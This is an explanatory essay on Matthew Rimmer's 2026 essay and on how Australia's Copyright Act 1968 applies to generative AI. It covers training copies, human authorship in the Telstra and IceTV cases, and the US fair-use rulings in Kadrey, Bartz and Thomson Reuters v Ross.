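# Matthew Rimmer on copyright, generative AI and training data in Australia

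## Rimmer's writing and the copyright law behind it

To train a generative AI model, the kind of program behind chatbots and image generators, a developer copies a large collection of text, images or sound and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output resembles that material. Other people own the copyright in much of it. Authors, artists, newspapers and record companies have sued developers over the copying, mostly in the United States. In Australia, creators and technology companies are arguing over whether the Copyright Act 1968 should change.

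Matthew Rimmer is Professor in Intellectual Property and Innovation Law at the Queensland University of Technology in Brisbane. According to his QUT profile, he completed his doctorate in 2001 with a thesis on the social life of copyright law, and his books since then cover digital copyright, biotechnology patents, clean energy and Pacific trade. He also edited a handbook on Indigenous intellectual property (2015).

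### The 2026 essay

In *Night at the Artificial Museum*, Rimmer (2026) asks what the lawsuits over AI mean for galleries, libraries, archives and museums (the GLAM sector). The 60-page essay is in the open-access journal *Culture Unbound*.

Its opening example is Dataland, a museum of AI art in Los Angeles led by the artists Refik Anadol and Efsun Erkilic. Dataland plans to make installations from millions of photographs and other records supplied by partners such as the Smithsonian and London's Natural History Museum. Its founders promise to gather data ethically. According to Rimmer, a museum like this may be unable to claim copyright in what its machines produce, because copyright requires a human author, and it may infringe other people's copyright if its training material includes their work. Partnerships reduce the risk of infringement but do not remove it. A partner museum's consent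 may not be enough, because a museum that owns a photographic print often does not own the copyright in the photograph.

Rimmer then sorts the lawsuits by the type of work at stake: books, journalism, databases, art, music, performers' voices, film and computer programs. Four further parts deal with Creative Commons licensing, Indigenous intellectual property, law reform and other countries. Rimmer relies on a running list kept by the legal scholar Edward Lee for the number of cases. Lee counted 59 copyright suits against AI companies in United States courts in November 2025, up from 41 that April.

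Sorting by type of work helps museum readers, who can look up the part that matches a collection, but it makes a legal argument harder to follow. Whether a developer may copy protected material for training comes up in nearly every part, and Rimmer discusses two of the three early rulings he calls conflicting under books and the third under databases. He also leaves museums out for long stretches. At the end of the part on journalism, for instance, he connects the newspaper suits to the GLAM sector in one sentence, reasoning that museums often rely on news reporting for their exhibitions. In the introduction, Rimmer promises a part on reform options for the GLAM sector, but the part that follows is headed "United States Copyright Law Reform" and covers the United States Copyright Office and the dismissal of its head.

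Rimmer acknowledges that the essay "mainly looks at United States copyright law and policy", because most of the activity is there, and he calls its survey of cases provisional and incomplete. The essay covers Australian copyright policy in three paragraphs near the end, though the part on Indigenous intellectual property also draws on Australian writers.

For most of the essay, Rimmer quotes judges, litigants and lobby groups without choosing between them. In the conclusion, he briefly gives his own answer to the GLAM question. He describes the existing copyright exceptions for libraries, archives, galleries and museums as narrow and out of date, and doubts they would offer much protection to an institution running an AI project. He calls the litigation a "cautionary tale" for the sector.

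Australian readers also need to be careful with Rimmer's vocabulary, because his conclusion mixes terms from different legal systems. "Copyright subsistence" and copying a "substantial part" are terms from Australian and British law, where American lawyers would normally speak of copyrightability and substantial similarity. But he discusses them alongside fair use, an American defence that does not exist in Australia.

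### His other writing on AI

Little else by Rimmer on this subject has been found. In *The Wild West of Robot Law*, a short article for the magazine *Australasian Science*, Rimmer (2017) surveyed the regulation of robots from drones to surgery. In the one paragraph on copyright, Rimmer described robots improvising music at a QUT event and noted that the High Court of Australia nonetheless insists on human authorship. The article did not discuss training data. In October 2016, ahead of a QUT symposium on robotics, Nanowerk's *Robot law* (2016) quoted Rimmer on the general point that the legal system was struggling to keep up.

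In the 2026 essay, Rimmer cites two of his earlier works, a 2017 chapter on YouTube and music videos and a 2024–2025 encyclopedia entry on the Internet Archive. Neither is about AI, but he cites the encyclopedia entry for the suggestion that American courts may be changing their approach to fair use. Web searches turned up no submission by Rimmer to an Australian inquiry on AI and copyright and no press comment on the subject, although his full lists on QUT ePrints and the research archive SSRN may hold more. His recent public comments in QUT news posts concern tobacco control and the sharing of sustainable technology. His known views on training therefore all come from the 2026 essay, as do his known views on machine authorship, apart from one sentence from 2017.

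### How the Copyright Act 1968 works

Australian copyright law puts a series of questions in a fixed order, and a claim can fail at any of them.

The first question is whether copyright exists in a work at all, which lawyers call subsistence. For a literary work such as a novel, the Act requires that it be original, that it has been put into material form, and that it has a link to Australia through its author or place of first publication. (Treaties extend similar protection to most foreign works.) The standard for originality is low. The work must come from its author rather than from copying, and it must reflect some independent intellectual effort. Copyright doesn't require registration, and it normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.

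The first owner is usually the author, though an employer owns what most employees write as part of their jobs. The owner of copyright in a literary work has the exclusive right to reproduce it in material form, publish it, perform it in public, communicate it to the public (which includes putting it online) and adapt it. Under the Act, digitising a work counts as reproducing it. Because these rights arise automatically, anyone else needs permission before using the work in these ways. This default explains why ArtsHub's *An opt‑out system for AI companies to access creative works doesn’t gel* (2026) opposes schemes that would let developers use a work until its owner objects. Such schemes would make creators act to protect rights they already hold.

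A person infringes copyright by doing, or authorising someone else to do, one of the reserved acts in Australia without the owner's permission. Copying a "substantial part" of a work is enough, and Australian courts judge whether a part is substantial by its quality more than its quantity. They protect only the author's expression, not the underlying facts or ideas. In *IceTV v Nine Network* (2009), the High Court held that IceTV had not taken a substantial part of Nine's television schedules by reproducing the times and titles of programs, because the schedules expressed that information with so little originality.

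Finally, Australia and the United States have different exceptions to copyright. Australia has fair dealing, which covers only the purposes listed in the Act: research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, reporting the news, judicial proceedings and legal advice, and access for people with a disability. A use for any other purpose isn't covered, however reasonable it may be, and even a use for a listed purpose must be fair. For research or study, the Act sets out factors for judging fairness, including the amount copied, the effect on the market for the work, and whether the user could have bought a copy within a reasonable time at an ordinary price. The Act also treats copying a limited amount for research or study as fair, generally one chapter or ten per cent of a published book.

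Fair use, the American defence, is not limited to a closed list of purposes. A court weighs four statutory factors case by case: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the work's market. Under the first factor, judges ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning it gives the copied material a new purpose or character. Rimmer reports that the United States Copyright Office expects the first and fourth factors to carry considerable weight in AI cases. A developer in California can therefore argue that training is a new kind of use that the law should allow. In Australia, the same developer must first show that training falls within a listed purpose, even if the use is new.

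Parliament has not added a fair dealing purpose for AI. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Australia’s Productivity Commission proposes fair dealing for text and data mining*, Australian law in 2025 had no specific exception for AI training and no scheme to pay copyright owners for it. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), a lobby group for the creative industries, understands that the government is now considering several forms of intervention in licensing.

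### What training copies

Copyright infringement depends on acts of copying, so it matters how developers train their models. A developer first downloads the material, scrapes it from websites or scans it, and each method produces a copy on the developer's machines. Rimmer quotes a United States judge's account of how Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, obtained books. The company downloaded millions of them from pirate sites; the law firm CBP (2025) puts the number at over seven million. It also bought printed books, tore off the bindings, scanned every page and kept the files in a central library, from which it selected sets of books for training. Engineers then typically clean the files, remove duplicates and convert the text into tokens, which are numbered fragments of words, and this processing makes further copies. During training, computers load the tokens into memory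 in batches. The model predicts each next token, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, to make the right prediction slightly more likely. The finished model is a very large file of weights. It doesn't store the books as files, but models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training material, so lawyers disagree over whether the weights themselves are a copy.

### One novel, from Brisbane to a chatbot

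Suppose an author living in Brisbane finishes a novel, and an Australian press publishes it as a paperback and an e-book. CBP reduces an author's concerns about AI to two questions, one about training without permission and one about output that resembles the book, but this example raises others.

Copyright subsists in the novel from the moment the author saves the manuscript, which few would dispute. It is harder to establish who controls the rights, because the author may have kept the copyright and given the press an exclusive licence to publish. Whether that licence covers AI training depends on the wording of the contract, and a contract from before the AI boom may not mention it. An AI company seeking permission and a lawyer who wants to sue both need to know who controls the rights.

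Next, somebody uploads the e-book to a pirate site, and an AI developer downloads it into a training set. The developer now has the entire novel, so it has clearly copied a substantial part. Buying the e-book or scanning the paperback would not resolve the copyright problem in Australia either. The owner of a book may copy it into another format for private and domestic use, but that exception does not cover a company's training library. The remaining question is where the copying happened. If the developer downloaded the file in California, the Australian Act does not apply to the download, and the author has to sue under American law and face the fair use defence. Thomsons' *Copyright and AI training in Australia* identifies this as a likely obstacle for Australian owners, since most training takes place offshore. A lawyer interviewed in Thomson Reuters' *On a collision course* considers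 it an open question whether protecting Australian creators from offshore training needs new legislation.

The author also has to find out that the download happened. Rimmer cites a *Guardian* report from March 2025 about Australian authors who were "livid" that Meta may have used their books. But a court will want proof that a particular book was in a particular training set.

If the developer trains the model in Australia, the question is whether the further copies fall within a fair dealing purpose. Research or study is the only plausible candidate. The Act defines neither word, as Macquarie University's staff guidance points out, and the university reads them broadly enough to include any inquiry or investigation. That reading gives the developer an argument. But copying a whole novel goes far beyond the safe harbour of one chapter or ten per cent, so the developer would have to show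 that the dealing was fair, which is difficult for a commercial product that competes with authors. Jensen and other lawyers at Ashurst think that training a for-profit service on e-books, whether pirated or purchased, could lead to a different result in Australia from the one in the United States. Their reading of the Act does not rest on any Australian judgment on training. When Rimmer wrote, no Australian court had decided whether training amounts to the "theft" that a Senate committee called it. In November 2026, The Queenslander's *Artists eye class action over AI copyright 'theft'* reported that Australian artists were still only considering a case.

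The developer then offers the model to the public, and people in Brisbane start using it. If the weights contain a copy of the novel, supplying the model in Australia might infringe copyright even though it was trained abroad. If they don't, the author has to base any claim on the chatbot's answers.

A user who asks for the opening chapter and gets two pages almost word for word has probably received a substantial part of the novel, and the question becomes whether the user or the company made the copy. A short plot summary is much safer because it mostly conveys ideas, although a summary that follows the story scene by scene is more likely to infringe. The Act doesn't protect style, so a new story in the author's style normally takes nothing that copyright protects, though authors may resent this imitation most because it competes with their next book. Authors also have moral rights, including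 the right to be named as author, and Rimmer notes that such rights may matter more outside the United States, whose law concentrates on economic interests. An answer that reproduces the novel's prose without the author's name could also raise a moral rights claim.

Finally, the user may like the imitation enough to publish it as a short story. This raises the question of subsistence again, this time about whether anyone owns the copyright in the machine's text if no human wrote it.

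## Whether a machine-made work can have an author

In Rimmer's view, a machine-made work cannot have an author. He writes in the introduction to the 2026 essay that copyright law "requires human authorship for copyright subsistence", and he bases his warning to museums such as Dataland on this premise. He states it as a general rule without tying it to a country. The one authorship dispute he describes in his part on artistic works is American.

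That dispute began when Stephen Thaler asked the United States Copyright Office to register a picture and named a computer system, the "Creativity Machine", as its sole author. The Office refused. A federal judge, Beryl Howell, upheld the refusal in 2023, and an appeals court agreed in March 2025, reasoning that many provisions of the American statute make sense only if authors are human. The passages that Rimmer quotes show that the ruling is narrow. Thaler had presented the picture as the work of a machine alone. He later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the appeals court would not consider this argument because he had waived it before the Office. Howell also left open how much human input would make the user of an AI system an author, so the rulings do not settle whether someone who spends an afternoon prompting an image generator is the author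 of the result.

### The argument under the Australian Act

Before generative AI existed, Australian judges had already held that a copyright work needs a human author, in disputes over television schedules, phone books and chemical safety sheets. They reasoned from the requirement of originality, which means that a work must originate with an author.

The next premise is that the author must be a human being. No section of the Act states this outright, and it defines "author" only for photographs, as the person who took the picture. In the High Court of Australia's *IceTV Pty Limited v Nine Network Australia Pty Limited* (2009), Justices Gummow, Hayne and Heydon pointed to provisions that depend on an author who lives, works and dies. The copyright term is measured from the author's death. An unpublished work qualifies only if its author was a "qualified person", such as an Australian citizen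 or resident. An employer's ownership of copyright depends on an employee having written the work. Later judges have read this passage as requiring the author to be an actual person.

Originality requires a human author to put independent intellectual effort into the work's material form, meaning the words or images as someone first records them. The result need not be novel or have literary merit. For example, a traveller's journeys may be essential to a guidebook, but only the writing counts as authorship.

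The last premise is factual. If an automated process settles the form of the work, no person has contributed the right kind of effort, so the work has no author and copyright does not subsist in it. Disputes about AI will mostly concern this premise, and a court would have to examine it separately for each work, because the same program can do nearly everything for one user and very little for another.

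### Schedules, directories and safety sheets

People and software together produced the schedules in IceTV. Nine's programming director pencilled evening shows into a notebook months ahead, and colleagues added daytime shows and synopses. One employee entered the details in a database, and another used it to generate each weekly schedule. IceTV conceded that copyright existed in the schedules and won on infringement. The High Court therefore did not need to decide who their authors were, and its remarks on authorship were not strictly part of the ruling.

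The following year, the Federal Court of Australia applied those remarks in *Telstra Corporation Limited v Phone Directories Company Pty Ltd* (2010). Telstra and its subsidiary Sensis claimed copyright in the White Pages and Yellow Pages for 11 regions, and filed 91 affidavits from people who had worked on them. Staff sold larger entries, corrected errors and typed in about 15 per cent of the listings. But a computer system called Genesis selected the listings for each book, applied house rules on matters such as fonts and abbreviations, and sorted everything into a file that the printed directory would follow. One employee, Stewart Cooper, explained that to produce the file for the Port Macquarie White Pages, he filled in codes for the book, chose a printer and a date, and left the software to run, usually overnight.

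All three judges held that the directories had no copyright. Chief Justice Keane found that they were "overwhelmingly the work of the Genesis Computer System", and that none of the staff had any conception of the directories' final form. Justice Perram accepted that the directories would have been original if people had done the same sorting by hand. He regarded software as a tool whose user is ordinarily the author, as a novelist using a word processor is. But the user must direct or fashion the form of the work, and Cooper had not. Perram compared the process to a plane flying on autopilot. In 2002 the same court had protected Telstra's directories because compiling them took so much labour and expense, but Telstra lost that protection under the human-author rule.

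In the Federal Court of Australia's *Acohs Pty Ltd v Ucorp Pty Ltd* (2012), both companies supplied the safety data sheets that must accompany hazardous chemicals, and they were rivals. Acohs kept the data for some 200,000 sheets in a database, and when a customer requested a sheet, a program assembled the HTML code to display it. Acohs claimed copyright in the code as well as the sheets, arguing that the programmers who wrote the routines and the staff who typed in the chemical data were joint authors. The trial judge, Justice Jessup, disagreed. The staff were not programmers and had never had the code in mind, and the programmers, according to IPwars' *Acohs v Ucorp or the limits of implied licences* (2012), were not collaborating with the staff who later entered the data.

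Jessup did find copyright in the sheets that Acohs's own employees had written, though not in those they had transcribed from other companies' documents. The appeal court largely upheld his decision. Its final orders, reproduced in a later Federal Court of Australia judgment, stop Ucorp from copying without a licence the sheets listed as authored by Acohs. A single document on a customer's screen could therefore contain both human-written text that copyright protected and machine-written code that it did not. Much AI-assisted work will also combine protected and unprotected material.

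McCutcheon (2012), in *The vanishing author in computer-generated works*, notes that in IceTV the High Court barely touched on whether the system's designer could be the author instead, and that the Telstra judges did not consider it directly, apparently because nobody had proved who built the software. An AI developer would have difficulty with the argument anyway. Its engineers do not know what poem a user will request, so it is hard to describe their effort as going into the form of that poem.

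### A poem, a picture and a catalogue

If a user types "write a sonnet about a flooded river" into a chatbot and publishes the result unchanged, an Australian court would very probably find no author. The user chose the subject and the type of poem, which is close to Cooper choosing the year and region of a directory, but the model produced the words. The United States Copyright Office would reach the same result. In its January 2025 report on copyrightability, which Rimmer summarises, the Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output of current systems. The report has no force in Australia, but the Office and Justice Perram both look for human control over the expression. If the user had pasted in a stanza of their own and it had remained in the output, the Office would accept copyright in that stanza, and an Australian court probably would too.

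It can be hard to prove that a sonnet is machine-made. Australia has no copyright register, so no official asks who wrote a work. If a book was first published in Australia and carries a publisher's name but no author's, a court presumes that copyright exists and that the publisher owns it, unless the evidence establishes otherwise. Telstra could not use this presumption because its own evidence showed how Genesis had made the directories. A publisher of machine-written poems is unlikely to volunteer similar evidence, such as the prompts.

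In the second, harder case, an artist writes 200 prompts, picks one image, repaints the faces, removes a building and changes the light. The repainting is ordinary authorship, and the Copyright Office likewise accepts copyright in a person's creative changes to AI output. Protection for the untouched parts is less certain. In IceTV, the High Court of Australia explained that a part which did not originate with the author does not count as a substantial part of the work. A rival who copied only the machine-made background might therefore escape liability, even though the artist owned copyright in the finished picture.

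The prompting might also count for more in Australia than it does with the Copyright Office. An artist who rejects 199 images because they do not match a picture already in mind can argue, as Cooper could not, that they were directing the form of the work. The counter-argument is that choosing between finished images is closer to buying a picture than drawing one, since the model still determines where each line goes. Neither Telstra nor Acohs settles this, because nobody in those cases had guided the software through repeated attempts. An artist who wants to rely on their prompting would benefit from keeping the prompts, the rejected images and the layers of the edited file.

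In the last case, a museum uses software to extract every record in its collection database, sort the records by artist and date, and lay them out as a catalogue. The museum may have spent decades gathering the information, but after Telstra that work does not make the catalogue an original compilation. A curator can change the result by selecting and ordering the objects with readers in mind. An employee named Campbell made similar choices in the Federal Court of Australia case *Tonnex International Pty Ltd v Dynamic Supplies Pty Ltd* (2012), when he made a chart of about 2,800 printer products from his company's database. The trial judge found that Campbell had used skill and judgment in deciding which information customers needed and how to arrange it in columns, and the appeal court upheld the finding that copyright subsisted in the chart. The Copyright Office also accepts creative selection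 and arrangement as authorship.

If curators wrote the catalogue's descriptions, the descriptions can have their own copyright even if the compilation has none. Descriptions that a language model wrote from the database fields are in much the same position as the sonnet. Rimmer's warning to museums therefore holds for fully automated output, but a museum whose staff write, select and edit can own more than his general statement suggests.

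### Proposals to change the rule

McCutcheon thinks the Australian cases leave too much without protection, and that Parliament must fill the gap if courts will not take a broader approach to authorship. A follow-up article, *Curing the authorless void*, evaluates three ways to fill it.

Since 1988, British law has treated the person who made the arrangements necessary for the creation of a computer-generated work as its author. New Zealand has a similar rule, and Clifford Chance's *The copyright conundrum* (2019) recounts that an Australian review committee recommended one in 1994, without success. Such a rule would probably have given Telstra's directories an author. Supporters argue that owners need the incentive. Rita Matulionyte and Courtney White hold, according to Macquarie University's summary of their article, that Australian law discourages people from using AI to create new works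 because it leaves AI-generated content unprotected.

The incentive argument looks weak for chatbots, because huge numbers of people use them without any promise of copyright. The British rule, which treats whoever made the arrangements for a work as its author, is also hard to apply to them. If a chatbot writes a poem, the user arranged for it by typing a prompt, but the developer also did so by building and training the model, and a third company may have supplied the app. Even a work with an author under this rule could fail the originality test if Australian courts went on requiring independent intellectual effort. The rule may not last in Britain either, where the government opened a consultation in December 2024 on whether to keep, amend or remove it.

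Parliament could instead create a separate, shorter right. In Telstra, Chief Justice Keane mentioned the European Union's database directive as a possible model but left the choice to Parliament. The European right lasts 15 years and rewards substantial investment in a database, so it does not need an author. That suits a phone directory or a museum catalogue much better than a poem generated in seconds. But if machine-made works received a shorter right, people would be tempted to pass them off as human to get the longer term. The US Copyright Office considered both options and concluded that nobody had made the case for extra copyright or a special right in AI-generated content.

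Creative Commons, the organisation behind the open licences of the same name, would leave AI output in the public domain. Rimmer quotes its policy director, Brigitte Vézina, who wrote in 2021 that "there should be no copyright on AI-generated content". He does not say whether he agrees. Australian law already comes close to this position for fully automated works. The advantage of the position is that a company cannot generate a million images and then sue people whose pictures resemble them. The disadvantage is that competitors can copy an expensive product from a business like Telstra without paying. Courts would still have to decide when a work with some human input stops being AI-generated.

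The best case for reform is therefore limited to automated compilations that are expensive to make and easy to copy. It does not extend to the poem, and for the repainted picture, clearer guidance on authorship would be more useful than a new right.

In October 2025, the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, announced that the Australian government's Copyright and AI Reference Group would examine how copyright applies to material generated with AI, and whether the law needs clarifying or updating. Rimmer quotes the announcement but does not mention this part. The US Copyright Office had considered a similar question that January and concluded that existing American law was adequate. Australia could also leave its law unchanged and let the courts decide which material generated with AI is protected. But Australian artists have no register or Copyright Office decisions to consult, so they would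 have to wait for someone to sue.

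## Whether training a model on protected works infringes copyright

Copyright owners have sued over AI training, and American judges have begun to rule. Rimmer describes the first decisions on books, from June 2025, as "mixed". In his conclusion, he describes these two decisions and an earlier one about a legal database as conflicting. In each case, a developer had copied protected text without permission and relied on fair use, the open-ended American defence.

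### Kadrey v Meta

Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta over its Llama language models. Meta had downloaded their books from shadow libraries, websites offering pirated copies, and trained the models on the full text. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta. He found the use highly transformative, because people buy a book to read it, whereas Llama is a tool that can draft an email or write code. He said the creative nature of the books favoured the authors, but copying them whole did not count against Meta, since a complete book is more useful for training than an extract.

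The authors lost mainly on market harm. They argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but Meta's expert could not extract more than about 50 words from any of them. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria considered this circular, because the owner forgoes a fee in every case of fair use. He thought a third argument, market dilution, was much stronger, but the authors had hardly made it. A model trained on novels can help people produce large numbers of competing novels, which may take readers from the originals even if they copy none of the text.

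Rimmer quotes Chhabria's prediction that plaintiffs with better evidence of market effects "will often win", and his explanation that these plaintiffs "made the wrong arguments". The law firm Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025) describes the comments on dilution as dicta, meaning the decision did not depend on them and other judges can ignore them.

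### Bartz v Anthropic

Two days earlier, Judge William Alsup of the same court had ruled on the books that Anthropic collected for Claude. He required a separate justification for each kind of copy.

Alsup held that the copies Anthropic used to train particular models were fair. Only the creative nature of the books weighed against the company, and he called the technology among the most transformative that many people will see in their lifetimes. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave its users copies of their books. Alsup compared competition from machine-written books to the competition that comes from teaching schoolchildren to write well, which copyright does not prevent.

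Scanning the purchased books was fair use for a different reason. Anthropic destroyed each paper copy and did not share the digital one, so it still had one copy of each book it had paid for, in a more convenient format.

Alsup found that every fair use factor went against Anthropic's pirated library, so keeping it was not fair use. Anthropic's employees had said that the company would keep the files "forever", even those it had decided never to train on. Alsup also declined to approve other copies that Anthropic had made from its library but not used for training.

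Both judges therefore allowed the training itself. According to the law firm Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs Is Fair Use*, they disagreed on whether copyright law recognises dilution as a harm and whether taking books from pirate sites defeats the defence. Chhabria judged Meta's downloading of pirated books by its eventual purpose, training, while Alsup treated building a permanent library as a separate use. A developer that downloads a pirated novel, trains on it once and deletes it would probably be safe under Chhabria's approach. Under Alsup's, it would be in a better position than Anthropic was, but he doubted that any developer could justify pirating a book it could have bought.

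When Rimmer wrote, Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with the authors was still a proposal, and he quotes Alsup wondering whether he could hold his nose and approve it. The court gave final approval in July 2026, as The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The settlement pays for the pirated copies, not for training. No higher court will now review the training ruling, so it remains the opinion of one trial judge. Two law firms have appealed, but they are contesting their exclusion from the legal fees, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*. Many Australian authors will receive nothing, because the settlement covers only books registered with the United States Copyright Office in time.

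Rimmer also writes that copyright owners had launched an appeal in Kadrey, but no appeal has gone ahead. Chhabria's order decided only part of the case, so the authors needed his permission to appeal early. They asked for it in June 2026 on the downloading point but not the dilution ruling, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026). Chhabria refused in July. In his order, quoted in the same blog's *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors' motion to seek an interlocutory appeal* (2026), he conceded that "Judge Alsup's opinion makes a good point", but he wanted the appeal court to consider the issues together after a final judgment.

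That judgment is some months away. Claims that Meta distributed pirated books while downloading them are still pending in Kadrey, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*, and Chhabria will hear argument on them in February 2027. PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026) reports that the first trial in a related case against Meta, brought by the publisher Entrepreneur Media, is due to start on 3 May 2027.

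### Thomson Reuters v Ross

Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered lawyers' plain-English questions with passages from American judgments, which nobody owns. To train it, Ross hired a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". LegalEase's writers took many of the questions from the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. A headnote is an editor's short summary of a point of law in a judgment.

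In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, wanted a jury to decide whether Ross's use of Thomson Reuters' headnotes was fair. In 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 headnotes. He found that the use was not transformative because Ross had used them to make a competing research tool. He gave most weight to market harm, including harm to a potential market for AI training data. Rimmer notes that the Authors Alliance, an American group of authors who favour broad access to knowledge, accused Bibas of imagining that market. Unlike Bibas, the trial judges Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost training fees as a harm.

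The Third Circuit, the appeals court for the region, upheld the result on 29 September 2026. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) calls the decision the first of its kind by a US appeals court. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched. Thomson Reuters had also used the headnotes to train its own search tool.

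Ross lost even though its users never saw a headnote, so copying during training can infringe without any infringing output. But the court emphasised that Ross's program was not generative and produced no new expression. Meta and Anthropic can argue that their models do produce new expression, and that a general chatbot does not replace any particular book. A company that trained a novel-writing service on novels would find it harder to distinguish its case from Ross's. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect other litigants to test the ruling's reach almost immediately.

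Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the ruling's treatment of merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect words when there are very few ways to express an idea. The objection has some merit because many headnotes closely follow the judge's own language, but it applies much more to legal summaries than to novels.

### Who will settle the American question

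The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit is unlikely to resolve the disagreement, although Rimmer suggests it may have to. It is a specialist court known mainly for patents, and copyright appeals normally go to the court for the region where the trial took place. Ross went to the Third Circuit, an appeal in the Meta cases would go to the Ninth, and the authors' suits against OpenAI in New York would go to the Second. The Federal Circuit can hear a copyright dispute when the same lawsuit includes a patent claim, as in Oracle's case against Google, but it then follows the regional court's view of copyright. Rimmer may have meant the federal appeals courts in general, since his conclusion refers to "Federal Circuit appellate courts". Those courts can disagree, and only the Supreme Court or Congress, both of which he also mentions, could impose one answer.

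The United States Copyright Office released a pre-publication report on the question in May 2025, a few weeks before the rulings on books. According to Rimmer, the Office concluded that some training will be fair use and some will not. It considered non-commercial research likely to be fair if the model's output does not reproduce the works. It considered a fair use defence unlikely to succeed if a developer copies expressive works from pirate sites to generate competing content when it could reasonably have bought a licence. It also warned that the effect on markets could be of "unprecedented scale".

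Chhabria, unlike Alsup, takes a view of dilution close to the Office's. A technology trade association complained that the Office's theory of harm would let owners block almost anything that affected the market in general. The Authors Alliance objected to the timing of the Office's report because both book cases were awaiting decisions. Rimmer reports these reactions without saying whether he thinks the Office was right. The report does not bind American judges, and an Australian court could not use it to add a general fairness defence to the Act.

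### The Brisbane novel under Australian law

Rimmer does not analyse the Australian law on training beyond remarking that the courts have not settled the "theft" claim. Readers who want that analysis will need the Act and other scholars.

The fullest study is *Do You Copy?* by Wojciechowski and Simone (2025). They follow an image generator from the collection of its training data to its output and ask who might be liable at each stage. They find the Australian position "significantly more complex" than earlier scholars had recognised. Those scholars often assumed that training involves copying and went straight to the exceptions. Wojciechowski and Simone concentrate on images but think many of their points apply to other models.

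If a developer uses the Brisbane author's novel to train a model in a Sydney data centre, the first copy is the e-book or scan on the developer's server. The Act covers storage in any form, visible or not, so this copy is a reproduction. The tokenised version is a list of numbers that software can convert back into the same words, so a court would probably treat it as another reproduction. During training, the computers also briefly hold parts of the novel in memory.

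The Act has two exceptions for temporary copies. Section 43A covers copies made as part of the technical process of sending or receiving a communication, such as the copy a browser makes when someone opens a web page. It may protect a scraper's fleeting copy of a page but not the file the developer saves. Section 43B covers temporary copies that are an incidental and necessary part of using a copy of a work. The batches held in memory during training might qualify, but the stored training set would not, because developers keep it for months or years.

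Section 43B also does not apply if the temporary copy is made from an infringing copy, or from a foreign copy that would have infringed if its maker had produced it in Australia. A developer therefore could not rely on the section by assembling its library in California, where a court might accept fair use, and then sending the files to Sydney for training.

Fair dealing, Australia's closed list of exceptions, is also poorly suited to model training. A company that relies on the exception for research or study must justify copying a whole novel and show that research or study was its own purpose. In 1990 the Federal Court rejected this defence for a press-clipping service that copied articles for its clients. A chatbot company likewise could not rely on its users' research, and would have to argue that building the product was itself research. A university team that trains a small model to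 study Australian fiction and never releases it has a much better argument.

Some American scholars argue that training is a "non-expressive" use, because the developer wants statistical patterns and nobody reads the copies for their story or style. Wojciechowski and Simone also suggest that this idea could help Australian courts decide which acts the reproduction right should cover. The idea is attractive because copyright would then regulate dealings with a work as a work, as it does when people read or perform it. But the Act already defines storage very broadly, and a judge who accepted the argument for a complete novel on a company's server would need to explain why the reproduction right still covers an unread pirated e-book on someone's laptop.

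If courts reject this argument, Alsup's three categories matter much less in Australia. The training copies, the scans of purchased books and the pirated library would all probably infringe if the company made them in Sydney.

Whether the finished model infringes is less certain. The Act's definition of material form includes storing a substantial part of a work whether or not anyone can reproduce the work from it, which helps copyright owners. They would still have to prove that the weights contain a substantial part of their work. If a novelist's expert could extract only 50 words from the model, as with the books in Kadrey, the claim would probably fail. The weights are more likely to contain long passages of a famous novel that thousands of websites quote.

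Foreign courts have reached different conclusions. In November 2025 the English High Court held, in Getty Images v Stability AI, that an image model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the photographs used in training. A week later, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce almost word for word. The two decisions are partly compatible because the German judges had clear evidence of memorised text. An Australian judge could follow both by deciding, for each work and model, whether the model contains a copy of the work.

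### A server in California or a data centre in Sydney

If the developer downloads, tokenises and trains on the novel in California, American law governs the copies made at each step, even if the author, the publisher and most of the readers live in Queensland. The author could sue in the United States without registering the novel first, because that requirement applies only to American works. But without timely registration, the author could not claim statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss, and might spend more on lawyers than they recovered. The developer could also cite two Californian rulings in favour of training.

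If the same developer trained in Sydney, it could not rely on the American defence and would need an Australian exception or a licence, even though the copying and the harm to the author would be the same. An Australian business that trains a foreign model further on local novels could also be liable for its own copies, although it copied far less than the foreign developer. The rule may therefore affect where companies train their models more than whether they pay authors.

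Getty dropped its claim about training during its British trial because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain, which left it arguing about the model itself. An Australian copyright owner could try a similar argument, since the Copyright Act restricts importing an article for sale if making it in Australia would have infringed copyright. A court would have to decide whether a downloaded model is such an article and what the importer ought to have known about how it was made. The argument is weaker if a chatbot's model stays overseas and Australians use it through a website, so the owner may be left with a claim about the chatbot's answers.

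### The possible class action

No Australian court had ruled on these questions by late November 2026. The Queenslander reported that month that Shine Lawyers was investigating whether visual artists, authors and musicians have a claim. The firm is looking at OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic, all American companies, so it will have to address where they made their copies. It is investigating the operation of the models as well as their training, which may let it rely on events in Australia.

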